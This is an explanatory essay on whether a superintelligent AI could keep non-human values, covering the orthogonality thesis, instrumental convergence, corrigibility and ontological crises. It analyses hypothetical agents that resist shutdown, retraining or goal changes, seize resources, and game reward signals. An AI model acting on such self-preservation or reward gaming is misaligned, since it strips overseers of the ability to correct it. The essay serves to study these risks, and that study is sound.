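# Can a superintelligent AI keep values far from human ones?

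## What counts as non-standard values, and what it means to persist

An artificial agent is, roughly, an AI system that has goals in the outside world, holds beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve its goals. A superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued for more than twenty years about what a superintelligence would want, and in particular whether it could keep wanting something that no human would. The stock example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which describes a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Well-meaning programmers make a mistake in its goal system, and it starts turning the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip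 factories while resisting every attempt to change its goal.

The story assumes that such a mind is possible, that it would keep its goal while it learns and rebuilds itself, and that nobody else could stop it. The arguments for these three assumptions are quite different, and a few definitions help to distinguish the assumptions.

### Goals and expected utility

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. For most people, carrying an umbrella is an instrumental goal, since they do it to stay dry.

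Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, draws the same line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats outcomes as the things an agent prefers non-instrumentally, and acts as the things it prefers for the outcomes they may bring. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. The expected utility of an act is then the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the act makes each outcome:

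$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\, U(o)$$

Here $O$ is the set of outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. An expected-utility maximizer picks the act with the highest total.

In the encyclopedia's example, a walker thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking an umbrella means a dry but encumbered walk, worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, for an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the outcomes are instead worth 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and free, the walker's order of preference is the same, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The choice changes because it depends on the strength of the walker's preferences as well as their order.

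Nothing in the formula restricts what $U$ may reward. Decision theorists today mostly read utility as a measure of preference, not of pleasure or money, and the preferences need not be selfish. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the same point about AI, arguing that expected-utility maximization is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes and constrains only how the agent pursues them. That an agent maximizes expected utility is still a substantive assumption, and Tarsney is sceptical of the argument that any sufficiently optimized agent must come to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges to the theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. A real AI system may well have no explicit utility function.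 The formula describes idealized agents exactly, so arguments that rely on it apply to real systems only as far as the idealization does.

### How values can be strange

Human-compatible values are goals whose full pursuit would leave people alive and able to direct their own lives. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines agents that want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to calculate the decimals of pi forever. Neither goal is malicious, but an agent fully pursuing either could have reason to take unlimited resources and remove whatever might threaten it. A familiar goal can also fail the test. Bostrom had already warned of a superintelligence that serves only the people who built it, which would be bad for everyone else.

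Non-standard values are final goals far from human-compatible ones, or goals with a structure that no ordinary person's preferences have. By this definition, a goal can be very odd but harmless.

Values can be strange in content or in structure. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has values with strange content, since people value paperclips only as a means, if at all. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a hedonist whose values have a strange structure. He cares about pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday, so he would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, because the man could still be superb at prediction and planning, which is all that "intelligence" means in this debate.

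Some preferences are incoherent as well as bizarre. An agent with circular preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, has no utility function, since $U(A)$ would have to be greater than itself. In the discussion under *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, one sceptic gives circular preferences as a case where the structure of an agent's goals could limit how powerful it becomes. The preferences of Parfit's hedonist aren't circular on any given day, though his preferences on Monday conflict with those on Tuesday.

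Values can also be non-standard in their strength. David Hume held that it is not contrary to reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger. Everyone wants to avoid a scratch, but this man's preference is monstrous because of the weight he gives it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) brings weights into the argument about AI. It points out that an agent may have several final goals, and that the fact that survival would serve one of them does not show that it would serve the whole set. The paperclip maximizer is strange both because it wants paperclips and because it has no other values to weigh against them. Someone who loved paperclips and also loved people would be only a little odd.

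### Accidents and designs

A machine can acquire a strange goal by mistake. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) mentions the most obvious way this can happen: a designer fails to specify the final goal properly. Machine learning adds a less visible way, because training shapes a system through rewards and examples, and more than one goal may fit the same rewards. *Institutional AI* (2026) discusses mesa-optimizers, trained systems that search for good plans using an objective that may differ from the one their trainers used.

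Other strange goals are deliberate. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes that designers install a small set of values that keep a machine open to correction and shutdown, instead of trying to encode all of human morality. The design keeps these values separate from the reward for doing the task well, and higher-ranking values take priority over lower ones. The paper calls its target "amoral", and no ordinary person has preferences like that. They differ from ordinary human preferences largely in their strength, and this difference is intended.

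A goal's origin makes no difference to how an agent acts on it, because two agents with the same utility function, beliefs and options have the same reasons to act. Arguments that goals are stable therefore apply to good and bad goals alike. If capable agents protect whatever final goals they have, they will protect a paperclip goal that arose by accident during training. Bostrom uses the same reasoning to argue, more hopefully, that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will not deliberately remove its friendliness. A goal's origin does affect how much people know in advance. Designers who can reliably engineer a goal can predict, at least in outline, what the agent will aim at, but they may learn about an accidental goal from the agent's behaviour.

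### Six example agents

The arguments are easier to test on particular cases, and six are enough for most purposes.

- The paperclip maximizer gains utility from every additional paperclip, without limit.
- The collector wants only that a thousand paperclips stay safe. This is a limited goal, meaning one that a small, fixed amount of resources can fully satisfy. Its behaviour might still not be modest. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips and notes that, having made them, it could go on checking that it really had, so long as nothing else offered it more. A collector that is 99.9 percent sure of its paperclips can likewise gain a little by getting to 99.99, if the extra guards cost it nothing.
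- The future-Tuesday agent is Parfit's hedonist in a machine. On Monday it books the agonizing operation for the next day, and on Tuesday it wishes it hadn't. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post answering the philosopher Sharon Street, separates this agent from one whose indifference stays the same on Tuesdays themselves. Street's version of the steadier agent feels detached from pain on those days, so it may not really suffer. The post prefers an agent whose preferences refer to Tuesday as such, and which would feel the full agony if someone convinced it that the day was Wednesday.
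- The self-dulling agent wants to become less intelligent.
- The resource agent wants only to control more resources. It pursues as an end what the others pursue as a means.
- The shutdown-indifferent agent has some task to do but is indifferent to whether anyone switches it off, and a designer might build it that way for safety. Leaving survival off the list of final goals does not achieve this. The paperclip maximizer has no fondness for its own existence either, but a maximizer that is switched off makes no paperclips.

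### Instrumental convergence, and whether there are rivals

The maximizer's reason to stay switched on is a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals make the same few instrumental goals useful. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any efficient goal-directed system would tend towards four of them, which *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists as making itself more efficient, keeping its goal unchanged, getting resources, and avoiding destruction or shutdown. Nobody has to program these in. Bostrom's explanation is that some things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Matter and energy, for example, help with both making paperclips and calculating the digits of pi. An agent that stops wanting paperclips will probably make fewer of them,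 so a maximizer also has a reason to keep its goal. How much an agent needs these things, and for how long, depends on its goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, and adds that survival is then useful only until the coffee arrives. The collector is harder to place because its goal takes very few resources but has no end date.

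Not everyone accepts the thesis in this form. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, splits it into two claims, that certain things would help with most goals and that agents will therefore pursue them, and says the step from the first to the second needs its own argument. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, supposes that an agent's desires are picked at random and finds that rationality still favours some choices, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve the agent's desires. Tarsney also uses randomly generated utility functions, with no outcome favoured in advance, and concludes that there is some truth in calling power a convergent goal. But it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. *A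 Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Convergence is best taken as a tendency with exceptions. The self-dulling agent is an obvious exception, because it has no use for becoming smarter, except perhaps to find the fastest way to make itself less intelligent.

Whether an agent's values persist also depends on whether it has rivals. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses "singleton" for a world order with a single highest-level decision-making agency that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that no one could thwart. In a world of many rivals, other states overtake a badly run one, its people emigrate, and its neighbours offer a better model.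 A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and Bostrom thinks it might be stable for ever. The competitive disadvantage of a goal is the growth or power that an agent loses to rivals because it has that goal, so an agent without rivals has no such disadvantage. Rivalry also complicates convergence. If others have already secured the accessible resources, a latecomer may find nothing to expand into, and Bostrom concedes that strategic considerations among superintelligences may qualify his thesis in ways not yet understood.

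### What "persist" can mean

Whether strange values can persist is several questions, and people who disagree about it are sometimes answering different ones.

One question is whether the agent can exist at all. The orthogonality thesis implies that it can, since it holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects so complete a separation of intelligence from values as unrealistic. Even if the thesis is right, it doesn't follow that the agent will last. Bostrom himself grants that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for very long. Such a mind could exist, but fulfilling its desire would end its intelligence.

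Whether the goal survives is a further question, and learning, self-modification and competition threaten it in different ways. Training can alter a system's goals whether or not the system would approve. Value drift, a gradual change in goals that the agent did not choose, may happen without anyone intending it. In self-modification, the agent chooses to change its own program, weights or instructions, or to build its successor. A goal is reflectively stable if the agent would keep it after examining it, even when free to change it. A paperclip maximizer might pass that test and refuse every rewrite, then lose its goal in the next round of training. Or it might keep its goal but lose control of the world to the resource agent. Commenting on Arbital's entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano raised the possibility that systems which simply want to expand their own influence have a fundamental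 advantage, although he offered this as one way orthogonality might fail and not as a forecast.

A goal that survives all three may still be one that nobody else can live with. The maximizer could be very stable and still leave no room for other people. The collector wants so little that people might sensibly leave it alone, if they could trust it to stop hiring guards. If either were a singleton, it would not need anyone else's permission.

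People may be able to live with an agent that they cannot correct. An agent is corrigible if it does not resist correction, retraining or shutdown by those responsible for it. The peaceable collector has a reason to resist retraining, because a retrained collector might leave the paperclips unguarded. Conversely, the shutdown-indifferent agent may let people switch it off at any time, yet pursue something they find intolerable while it runs. If an agent is fully corrigible, its other goals last only as long as the people in charge want them to.

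## Can high intelligence go with any goal?

The orthogonality thesis is the usual reason for thinking that a paperclip maximizer could exist. In Bostrom's 2012 wording, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." On this view, knowing how intelligent an agent is reveals nothing about its final goals. Bostrom qualifies the claim with "more or less" and "in principle", and explains in a footnote that he means logical possibility. Giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be very hard in practice, even for people who knew how to build it.

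In Arbital's entry on the thesis, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. Suppose that aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip. People who accepted would study metallurgy and build factories. The weak form is that, since the task is manageable, some possible agent would do the same work unpaid, simply because it wanted paperclips. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself, because wanting paperclips adds no difficulty beyond that of making them. Impossible goals, such as having a number of apples on a table that is both even and odd, are not counterexamples, because a paid human would fail at those too. The strong form would be false if an agent could go on wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they were, since a person making them for money would not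 need that blind spot.

### Possible and likely

Showing that something is possible doesn't show that it is likely. Georges Perec wrote a whole novel in French without the letter e, but the next French novel is very unlikely to be written that way. Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, complains that people worried about AI often confuse the two. They defend the claim that almost any motive could go with high intelligence, which is easy to do. They then write as if they had shown that AI has a substantial chance of being hostile, or even that intelligence and motives are almost unrelated, so that a friendly AI would be extremely unlikely. The name "orthogonality thesis" adds to the confusion, since statisticians often call uncorrelated variables orthogonal.

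The number of possible minds can lead to the same mistake. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible minds, and Arbital's entry points out that any claim of the form "some mind has property P" then has that many chances to be true. This argument is very general, as the entry notes, and it yields no probabilities, because developers don't pick designs at random. Bostrom does say that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. He may be right, but that is a claim about engineering and needs its own support. The thesis rules out only the idea that any sufficiently intelligent machine must be kind.

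### The case for the thesis

The oldest argument that high intelligence can go with any goal comes from David Hume's theory of motivation. On this theory, reasoning about the world gives an agent beliefs, but the agent acts only if it also has a desire. If so, an agent can keep getting better at reasoning without gaining or losing any final goals. Learning can still change what it wants as a means to those goals. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to drink from a glass that holds petrol. If he found out, he would put the glass down, but he would still want a gin and tonic.

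Many philosophers reject Hume's theory, and Bostrom argues that orthogonality could survive without it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire might outweigh them. A very intelligent agent might also never form those beliefs. Or it might have nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires, and still steer the world towards a goal. Arbital's version of the thesis relies even less on Hume's theory. "How many paperclips would this plan produce?" is a factual question, and a maximizer could consist only of such questions and a rule for choosing the plan with the largest answer. Such a maximizer would never consider the value of human life, so it would have no view on it that could conflict with anyone else's.

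Armstrong makes a more constructive argument in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He sets aside the dispute about moral facts and asks what goals people could program, considering first agents that can exist at all, then AIs of roughly human ability, and then superhuman AIs.

He begins with AIXI, a mathematical description by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter of an ideal agent that knows nothing about its world at the start and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is just a number that arrives along with each observation. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced everything it has observed so far, treats each program as a hypothesis about the world, and gives shorter ones more weight. It then follows the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that scores best:

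$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, V(\pi, q)$$

Here $q$ runs over the programs that fit the observations, $\ell(q)$ is the length of a program in bits, and $V(\pi, q)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ would collect if $q$ described the real world. A program ten bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much. The formula does not restrict what the reward is for, so an engineer could tie it to paperclips, grains of sand or human welfare, and the learning and planning would work in the same way.

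No computer could run AIXI, and its computable relatives need absurd amounts of computing power. AIXI also maximizes its reward signal, not the number of paperclips in the world. According to Arbital's entry, it would not be easy to give one of those relatives, AIXI-tl, the goal of making diamonds in the outside world. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) gives a practical example: an agent that gets its reward from a camera pointed at a heap of paperclips may learn to stare at photographs. So AIXI shows that ideal intelligence can maximize any reward signal, which is a weaker claim than that it can pursue any goal. Armstrong describes another imaginary agent that avoids this problem. It is a computer of unlimited power outside the universe that works out the consequences of every action and advises an obedient agent inside.

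To connect these fantasies to the real world, Armstrong imagines asking such a super-agent to design an ordinary machine that achieves some goal as well as possible. If the super-agent would succeed, then the design exists, whether or not any human ever finds it. Someone who denies this about paperclips has to accept two surprising claims: that a rich society with a million years and every incentive could not design an efficient paperclip-making AI, and that a society devoted to paperclips could not make them efficiently. A critic might reply that the best machine for producing paperclips needn't have them as a goal. Armstrong uses a loose test for this, under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. For example, a machine that ends up making ice cream whatever happens has ice cream among its goals.

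Whether anyone could build these agents is a separate question. For AIs of about human ability, Armstrong starts from the variety of people. A digital copy of a person's brain would have that person's goals, so an AI could have any goal a human has ever had. Instrumental goals are even more varied, because a person with a gun to their head will do almost anything, from filing papers to bombing villages. Armstrong suggests combining the gunman and the victim in one program. A simple routine counts paperclips and punishes the rest of the system when there are too few, while a capable routine whose main goal is to survive makes the paperclips. This extends the range of goals, but the resulting paperclip maximizer is unstable, because the capable routine has a strong reason to disable the simple one. Armstrong thinks that a human-like subordinate would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own,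 like a hostage who comes to side with the kidnappers.

He thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when applied to superhuman AI, because the process that produces a superintelligence might lead to only some goals. One rival view, which he calls convergence, is that every superintelligence humans design would end up with one of a small set of goals, even if its designers wanted a different result, knew about the danger and took every precaution. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He also supposes that people could build an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers factual questions, and does so accurately. Anyone could then connect it to an AI of human ability whose goal was to make paperclips. That AI could ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to and choose the best one, so the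 two together would amount to a superintelligent paperclip maximizer.

This is a good argument against anyone who thinks an oracle is possible, but someone who thinks that such powers of prediction require particular goals will deny that it is. Armstrong admits that his case is weaker against the more modest view that highly intelligent agents can't have some large categories of goals. He doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for agents that people could build.

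### Coherent eccentrics

If reason sets no ends, even a person with very strange goals could reason with perfect consistency. Parfit argued that his future-Tuesday hedonist has irrational preferences, however well the man reasons from them. Sharon Street replied in 2009 by defending "ideally coherent eccentrics", her term for people whose values are bizarre but free of confusion.

Street first shows how hard it is to be Parfit's hedonist. As Petersen recounts it, Street's character Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic, knowing that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel. She must either pay for the anaesthetic or plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital, and on Tuesday she will remember every detail of the plan. Street then describes a coherent eccentric, whose odd evolutionary history detaches it from pain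 every Tuesday. Petersen accepts that this creature is coherent, but then it hardly seems eccentric, because on every day of the week it avoids the distress that pain usually causes. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* describes an agent with a lasting preference about Tuesdays, which is both coherent and strange.

Petersen uses Hortense to argue against Bostrom's claim that agents have an instrumental reason to keep their final goals. Hortense changes hers twice a week, so by Bostrom's standard she seems instrumentally irrational. Yet on Monday she does what that standard recommends, since the thugs are there to protect her Monday goal. Her problem is that she isn't one agent for the whole week. A machine built like her would waste a lot of effort fighting itself and might not get very far. The paperclip maximizer doesn't have this problem, because it wants the same thing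 every day. Hortense is therefore evidence against some strange ways of structuring values, but hardly any evidence against values with strange content.

### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

*What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) contrasts Hume's view with the view, which it attributes to Kantians, that some things are worth wanting and others are not, and that the desires of rational beings will converge as they learn more. The Kantian view suggests a three-premise argument about superintelligence.

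1. Objective moral truths exist.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Whoever knows them is motivated to act on them.

If all three are true, a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that moral truths exist. Only about 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the family of views that ties moral judgement to motivation, while about 45 percent favoured its rival, externalism. The argument needs both realism and internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27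 percent of these philosophers would hold both, but Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is presumably lower. The survey can't settle whether either view is true.

A superintelligence might learn moral truths easily, just as it would surely be good at mathematics even though nobody can see or touch numbers. The comparison helps only if moral errors eventually show up as errors in reasoning, as mistakes in arithmetic do. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, whom Petersen cites, thought there could be a fully coherent Caligula who seeks to maximize suffering. If so, an agent could remove every contradiction from its views and still want to maximize suffering. A moral realist can answer that intelligent beings simply come to see that suffering is bad. Bostrom responds that a superb planner might lack whatever faculty this requires.

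The most delicate part of the argument is the link between knowledge and motivation. Many internalists hold only that a moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence may be neither. Dung grants the argument a stronger internalism, on which a moral judgement motivates anyone who makes it, and finds that the argument still fails. He considers the amoralist, who might be a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives excellent advice but has no inclination to do what she says people ought to do. Strong internalists can admit that she exists, but they deny that she sincerely judges anything to be wrong. On their view, she uses the word as if in quotation marks. Likewise, a superintelligence that said killing is wrong while turning people into paperclips would not be making a genuine moral judgement, but it would still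 be killing people.

The argument therefore depends on what "knowing" morality means. If it means understanding morality as the amoral professor does, a superintelligence would presumably know morality but might not care about it. If knowing also requires caring, outstanding reasoning doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence would know morality.

Still, people do seem to reason their way out of final goals, so a machine might too. Dung offers two answers. The first is that the real final goals of humans may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up after reflection. That seems hasty, because a priest who loses his vocation after years of thought has apparently lost something he valued for its own sake. The second is that humans and AI systems are very different, and that training may set an AI's goals by a process that has little to do with its reasoning.

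A further, usually unstated assumption is that the moral truths are good news for humans. The Oxford University Press post warns that a superintelligence designed to be friendly might one day realize that people don't matter at all, and reluctantly set them aside. Häggström takes a more concrete case from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which the true morality is to maximize pleasure. A machine that acted on it would have reason to convert as much matter as possible, including human brains, into whatever yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Bostrom proposed a compromise of leaving the Milky Way to people and converting the other hundred billion or so galaxies. If moral discovery does lead to such a conclusion, a superintelligence could acquire values that are correct but not human-compatible.

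Petersen tries to reach a kinder conclusion by a different route. Even "maximize paperclips" is too vague to program. The goal doesn't specify whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that will never hold paper because all the paper and people have been turned into clips. The machine would have to learn what its goal is, which Petersen finds puzzling. If it corrects its goal by some deeper standard, that standard was already its real final goal, and if it has no deeper standard, the change is arbitrary. His solution is for the machine to seek coherence by adjusting its beliefs, plans and half-specified goals until they fit together, with all of them open to revision.

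Petersen argues that coherence over time should also lead a machine to consider other people's goals. Software can copy and rebuild itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's later self and its descendants. If a machine treats its successors' goals as continuous with its own, it should treat its designers' goals the same way, and it can work out that they wanted useful paperclips. The designers' goals are in turn continuous with everyone else's, and he thinks reconciling everyone's goals is more or less what ethics is. He gives about a 30 percent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical.

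The backward step, from an agent's successors to its makers, is hard to accept. An agent has a practical reason to want its successors to share its goals, since they will act on them. But judged by its present goals, it gains nothing from adopting its makers' wishes. People know roughly why evolution gave them sexual desire, and they use contraception anyway. Petersen also allows that a goal might be simple enough to need no learning, such as making paperclips of an exactly specified alloy, shape and size, and he says we would still be in serious trouble in that case.

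### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021) object to the use of the thesis in the larger argument for AI risk. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, they reduce that argument to two premises: superintelligent AI may arrive and escape human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They say an AI would need general intelligence to escape control, meaning ability in every field in which people can think. But the claim about goals is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at pursuing whatever goals one has. A machine with general intelligence could also think about ethics and about whether its goals were worth pursuing. If the two premises refer to different kinds of intelligence, the argument's conclusion does not follow. Müller and Cannon grant that instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly,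 though in their view superintelligence would not be the cause.

Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent player of the board game Go. Believers in AI risk expect it to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would think of these plans but not go on to realize that killing everyone is bad.

They list four claims that a defender of the risk argument might make about intelligent agents and their goals, and Häggström answers each one. The first is that such agents might be unable to reflect on their goals. Häggström replies that they then wouldn't be superintelligent. The second is that they might revise their goals but fail to act on the new ones. He replies that an AI's goal is whatever it acts towards. The third is that they might be able to reflect but not bother. He expects that they would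 sometimes reflect, and leaves open how often. The fourth is that they might reflect but never revise their goals, and he nearly agrees. An agent needs a standard to compare two goals, and a paperclip maximizer judges them by paperclips, so it would nearly always prefer the goal it already has. He allows only unusual exceptions, such as an ultimatum from a stronger AI.

He denies that any thought is closed to the Go player. It can consider whether killing everyone has negative utility. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false, and a good reasoner will reject it as it would any other false claim. If it means more violations of the Ten Commandments, or more suffering, the machine can agree and carry on, because preventing those isn't one of its goals.

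Häggström acknowledges a weakness in this. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked him why a brilliant paperclip maximizer couldn't outgrow its fixation on paperclips. He answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He now concedes that there is "a bit of circularity" in this answer, because it assumes that such stable final goals are possible. So the dilemma does mean that defenders of the risk argument have to say which ability they mean. Skill at achieving goals across a very wide range of situations seems to work for both premises. It would include understanding ethics well enough to predict and manipulate people who care about it. People still dispute whether anyone could understand ethics that well and be unmoved, and the example of the amoral professor is more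 useful for settling that than any definition of intelligence.

### Values that grow with intelligence

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues from biology that knowledge and values evolved together and are inseparable. A bitter taste, for example, is both an unpleasant sensation and a prediction of illness. An organism uses its values to judge what is relevant, and without them it would face the frame problem, the impossibility of checking every consequence that might matter. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can go in some $4 \times 10^{88}$ ways, and a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take $10^{2000}$ forms. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, avoid this search by directly generating plausible continuations, and what is plausible in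 human writing reflects human values. Heylighen argues that such a model, if asked to maximize paperclip production, would have zero probability of suggesting human flesh as a raw material, "except perhaps" through the influence of commentaries on the paperclip story itself.

Part of this argument is about which minds can exist. If any agent with a single overriding goal would be overwhelmed by the number of possibilities, a maximizer could never become very capable. But chess programs have a single goal and beat every human without examining anywhere near $10^{88}$ games, because they have ways of judging which lines deserve attention. The paid paperclip maker in Arbital's example would use all her sense of what is relevant without caring about paperclips for their own sake. An agent needs to know what matters *for its goal*, and that doesn't require a humane goal. Heylighen would answer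 that rules of thumb for chess don't carry over to an open-ended world, where many competing values keep an agent flexible. That may be true, but it is a claim about which minds work best rather than which can exist. He allows that a misguided company might build a single-minded maximizer, but calls it "astronomically unlikely" that the machine would become able to exterminate humanity.

He is more persuasive about what is likely. A system that learns what is relevant from human writing may well pick up human values too. Dung discusses a more cautious suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton, that learning to respond to evidence and to moral considerations may be fundamentally connected. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If he is right, amoral superintelligence would be possible but hard to achieve. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor also takes a middle position,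 the obliqueness thesis, which holds that values and beliefs are partly but not completely tied to each other.

Dung finds contrary evidence in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. Developers can train a system to become excellent at getting almost any reward. Video-game agents, for example, have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. Companies also use reinforcement learning on language models after training them on text, so human writing isn't the only influence on these models. Dung admits that nobody knows whether such a wide range of rewards could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. He also treats the reward as the system's final goal, which is too simple if several goals can fit the same rewards. For now, Heylighen's argument seems stronger as a forecast about one way of building AI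 than as a claim about which minds are possible.

### The agent that wants to be less intelligent

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis accept that it has limits. Armstrong says that the thesis, taken literally, "is false", and one of his examples is an agent that wants to be much less efficient. Such an agent would have trouble staying intelligent, and it is hard to see how it would have become intelligent in the first place. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, even indirectly, such as wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be less efficient. He also excludes goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as a goal it would need twenty years to consult each time. Bostrom adds that a very unintelligent system might not have the memory for complicated motives.

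Bostrom's exception, a mind with an *urgent* desire to be stupid, is narrow because it depends on the urgency. An agent that wanted to be stupid by the end of the next century would have good reason to stay intelligent until then, if only to make sure that nobody interfered with its plan. High intelligence can therefore coexist with this goal until the agent achieves it.

Most goals don't mention intelligence, so they don't conflict with it as directly. But Armstrong argues only that agents with a given goal and a given intelligence can exist, and doesn't try to show that the two can vary freely over time. Following a suggestion of Armstrong's, Häggström pictures an AI's goal as a point that may move through the space of possible goals. If orthogonality holds in this setting too, the point could come to rest almost anywhere. If moral convergence is right, it can come to rest in only one place.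 There might also be a moderate number of resting places, in which case designers would have to find out which are tolerable and start the AI close enough to one of those.

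## Does a strange goal survive learning?

Learning could change an agent's goal even if nobody edits the goal. An agent describes the world using a set of things and properties, called its ontology, and its goal refers to some of them. A capable agent will replace its ontology as it learns more, and the new one may not include what the goal referred to. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. Until the agent resolves the crisis, it can't plan, because its utility function doesn't cover the outcomes it needs to compare.

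Suppose a paperclip maximizer begins with a simple picture of the world, in which paperclips are one of several kinds of object in an office. Its utility is the number of paperclips. Then it learns about materials and comes to represent a paperclip as a length of steel wire bent into a double loop. It can still find every clip it used to count, but it now has to decide whether a half-straightened clip counts, a question it couldn't have asked before.

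Next it learns about atoms. A clip that weighs a gram contains roughly $10^{22}$ of them, mostly iron, and loses a few whenever anyone handles it. There is no exact number of atoms it can lose before it stops being a clip. People can ignore this, but an agent that wants as many clips as possible will look for the smallest and easiest thing to make that still counts as one, so it will put its effort into the cases where the concept is vague.

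Quantum mechanics poses a harder problem, because atoms are no longer clearly defined objects. De Blanc describes an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. It defines temperature by the movement of atoms, but its new model may not mention atoms at all. The maximizer would also have to decide what a clip is worth if the state of the world is a blend of arrangements, only some of which include the clip. Physics may not be finished, either. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* applies this problem to diamonds. A carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, and a proton consists of quarks, but unknown particles might underlie the quarks. A separate difficulty, according to the entry, is that people might know exactly what diamonds are and still not know how to find them inside the agent's model of its surroundings.

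Diamonds are an easy case because chemistry is enough to define them. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. It leaves the precise meaning of "bonded" to the reader, as long as the definition doesn't reward anything that plainly isn't diamond. Nobody can define a paperclip by its chemistry, because a paperclip is an object with a certain shape that people use for a certain purpose.

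### Translating a goal into a new model

de Blanc, who was then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposed a mechanical way out. The agent keeps its old utility function and builds a map that says, for each state of the new model, which states of the old model it corresponds to. The map can be uncertain. If $\phi(t \mid s)$ is the probability that new state $s$ corresponds to old state $t$, the utility of a new state is

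$$U_1(s) = \sum_{t} \phi(t \mid s)\, U_0(t)$$

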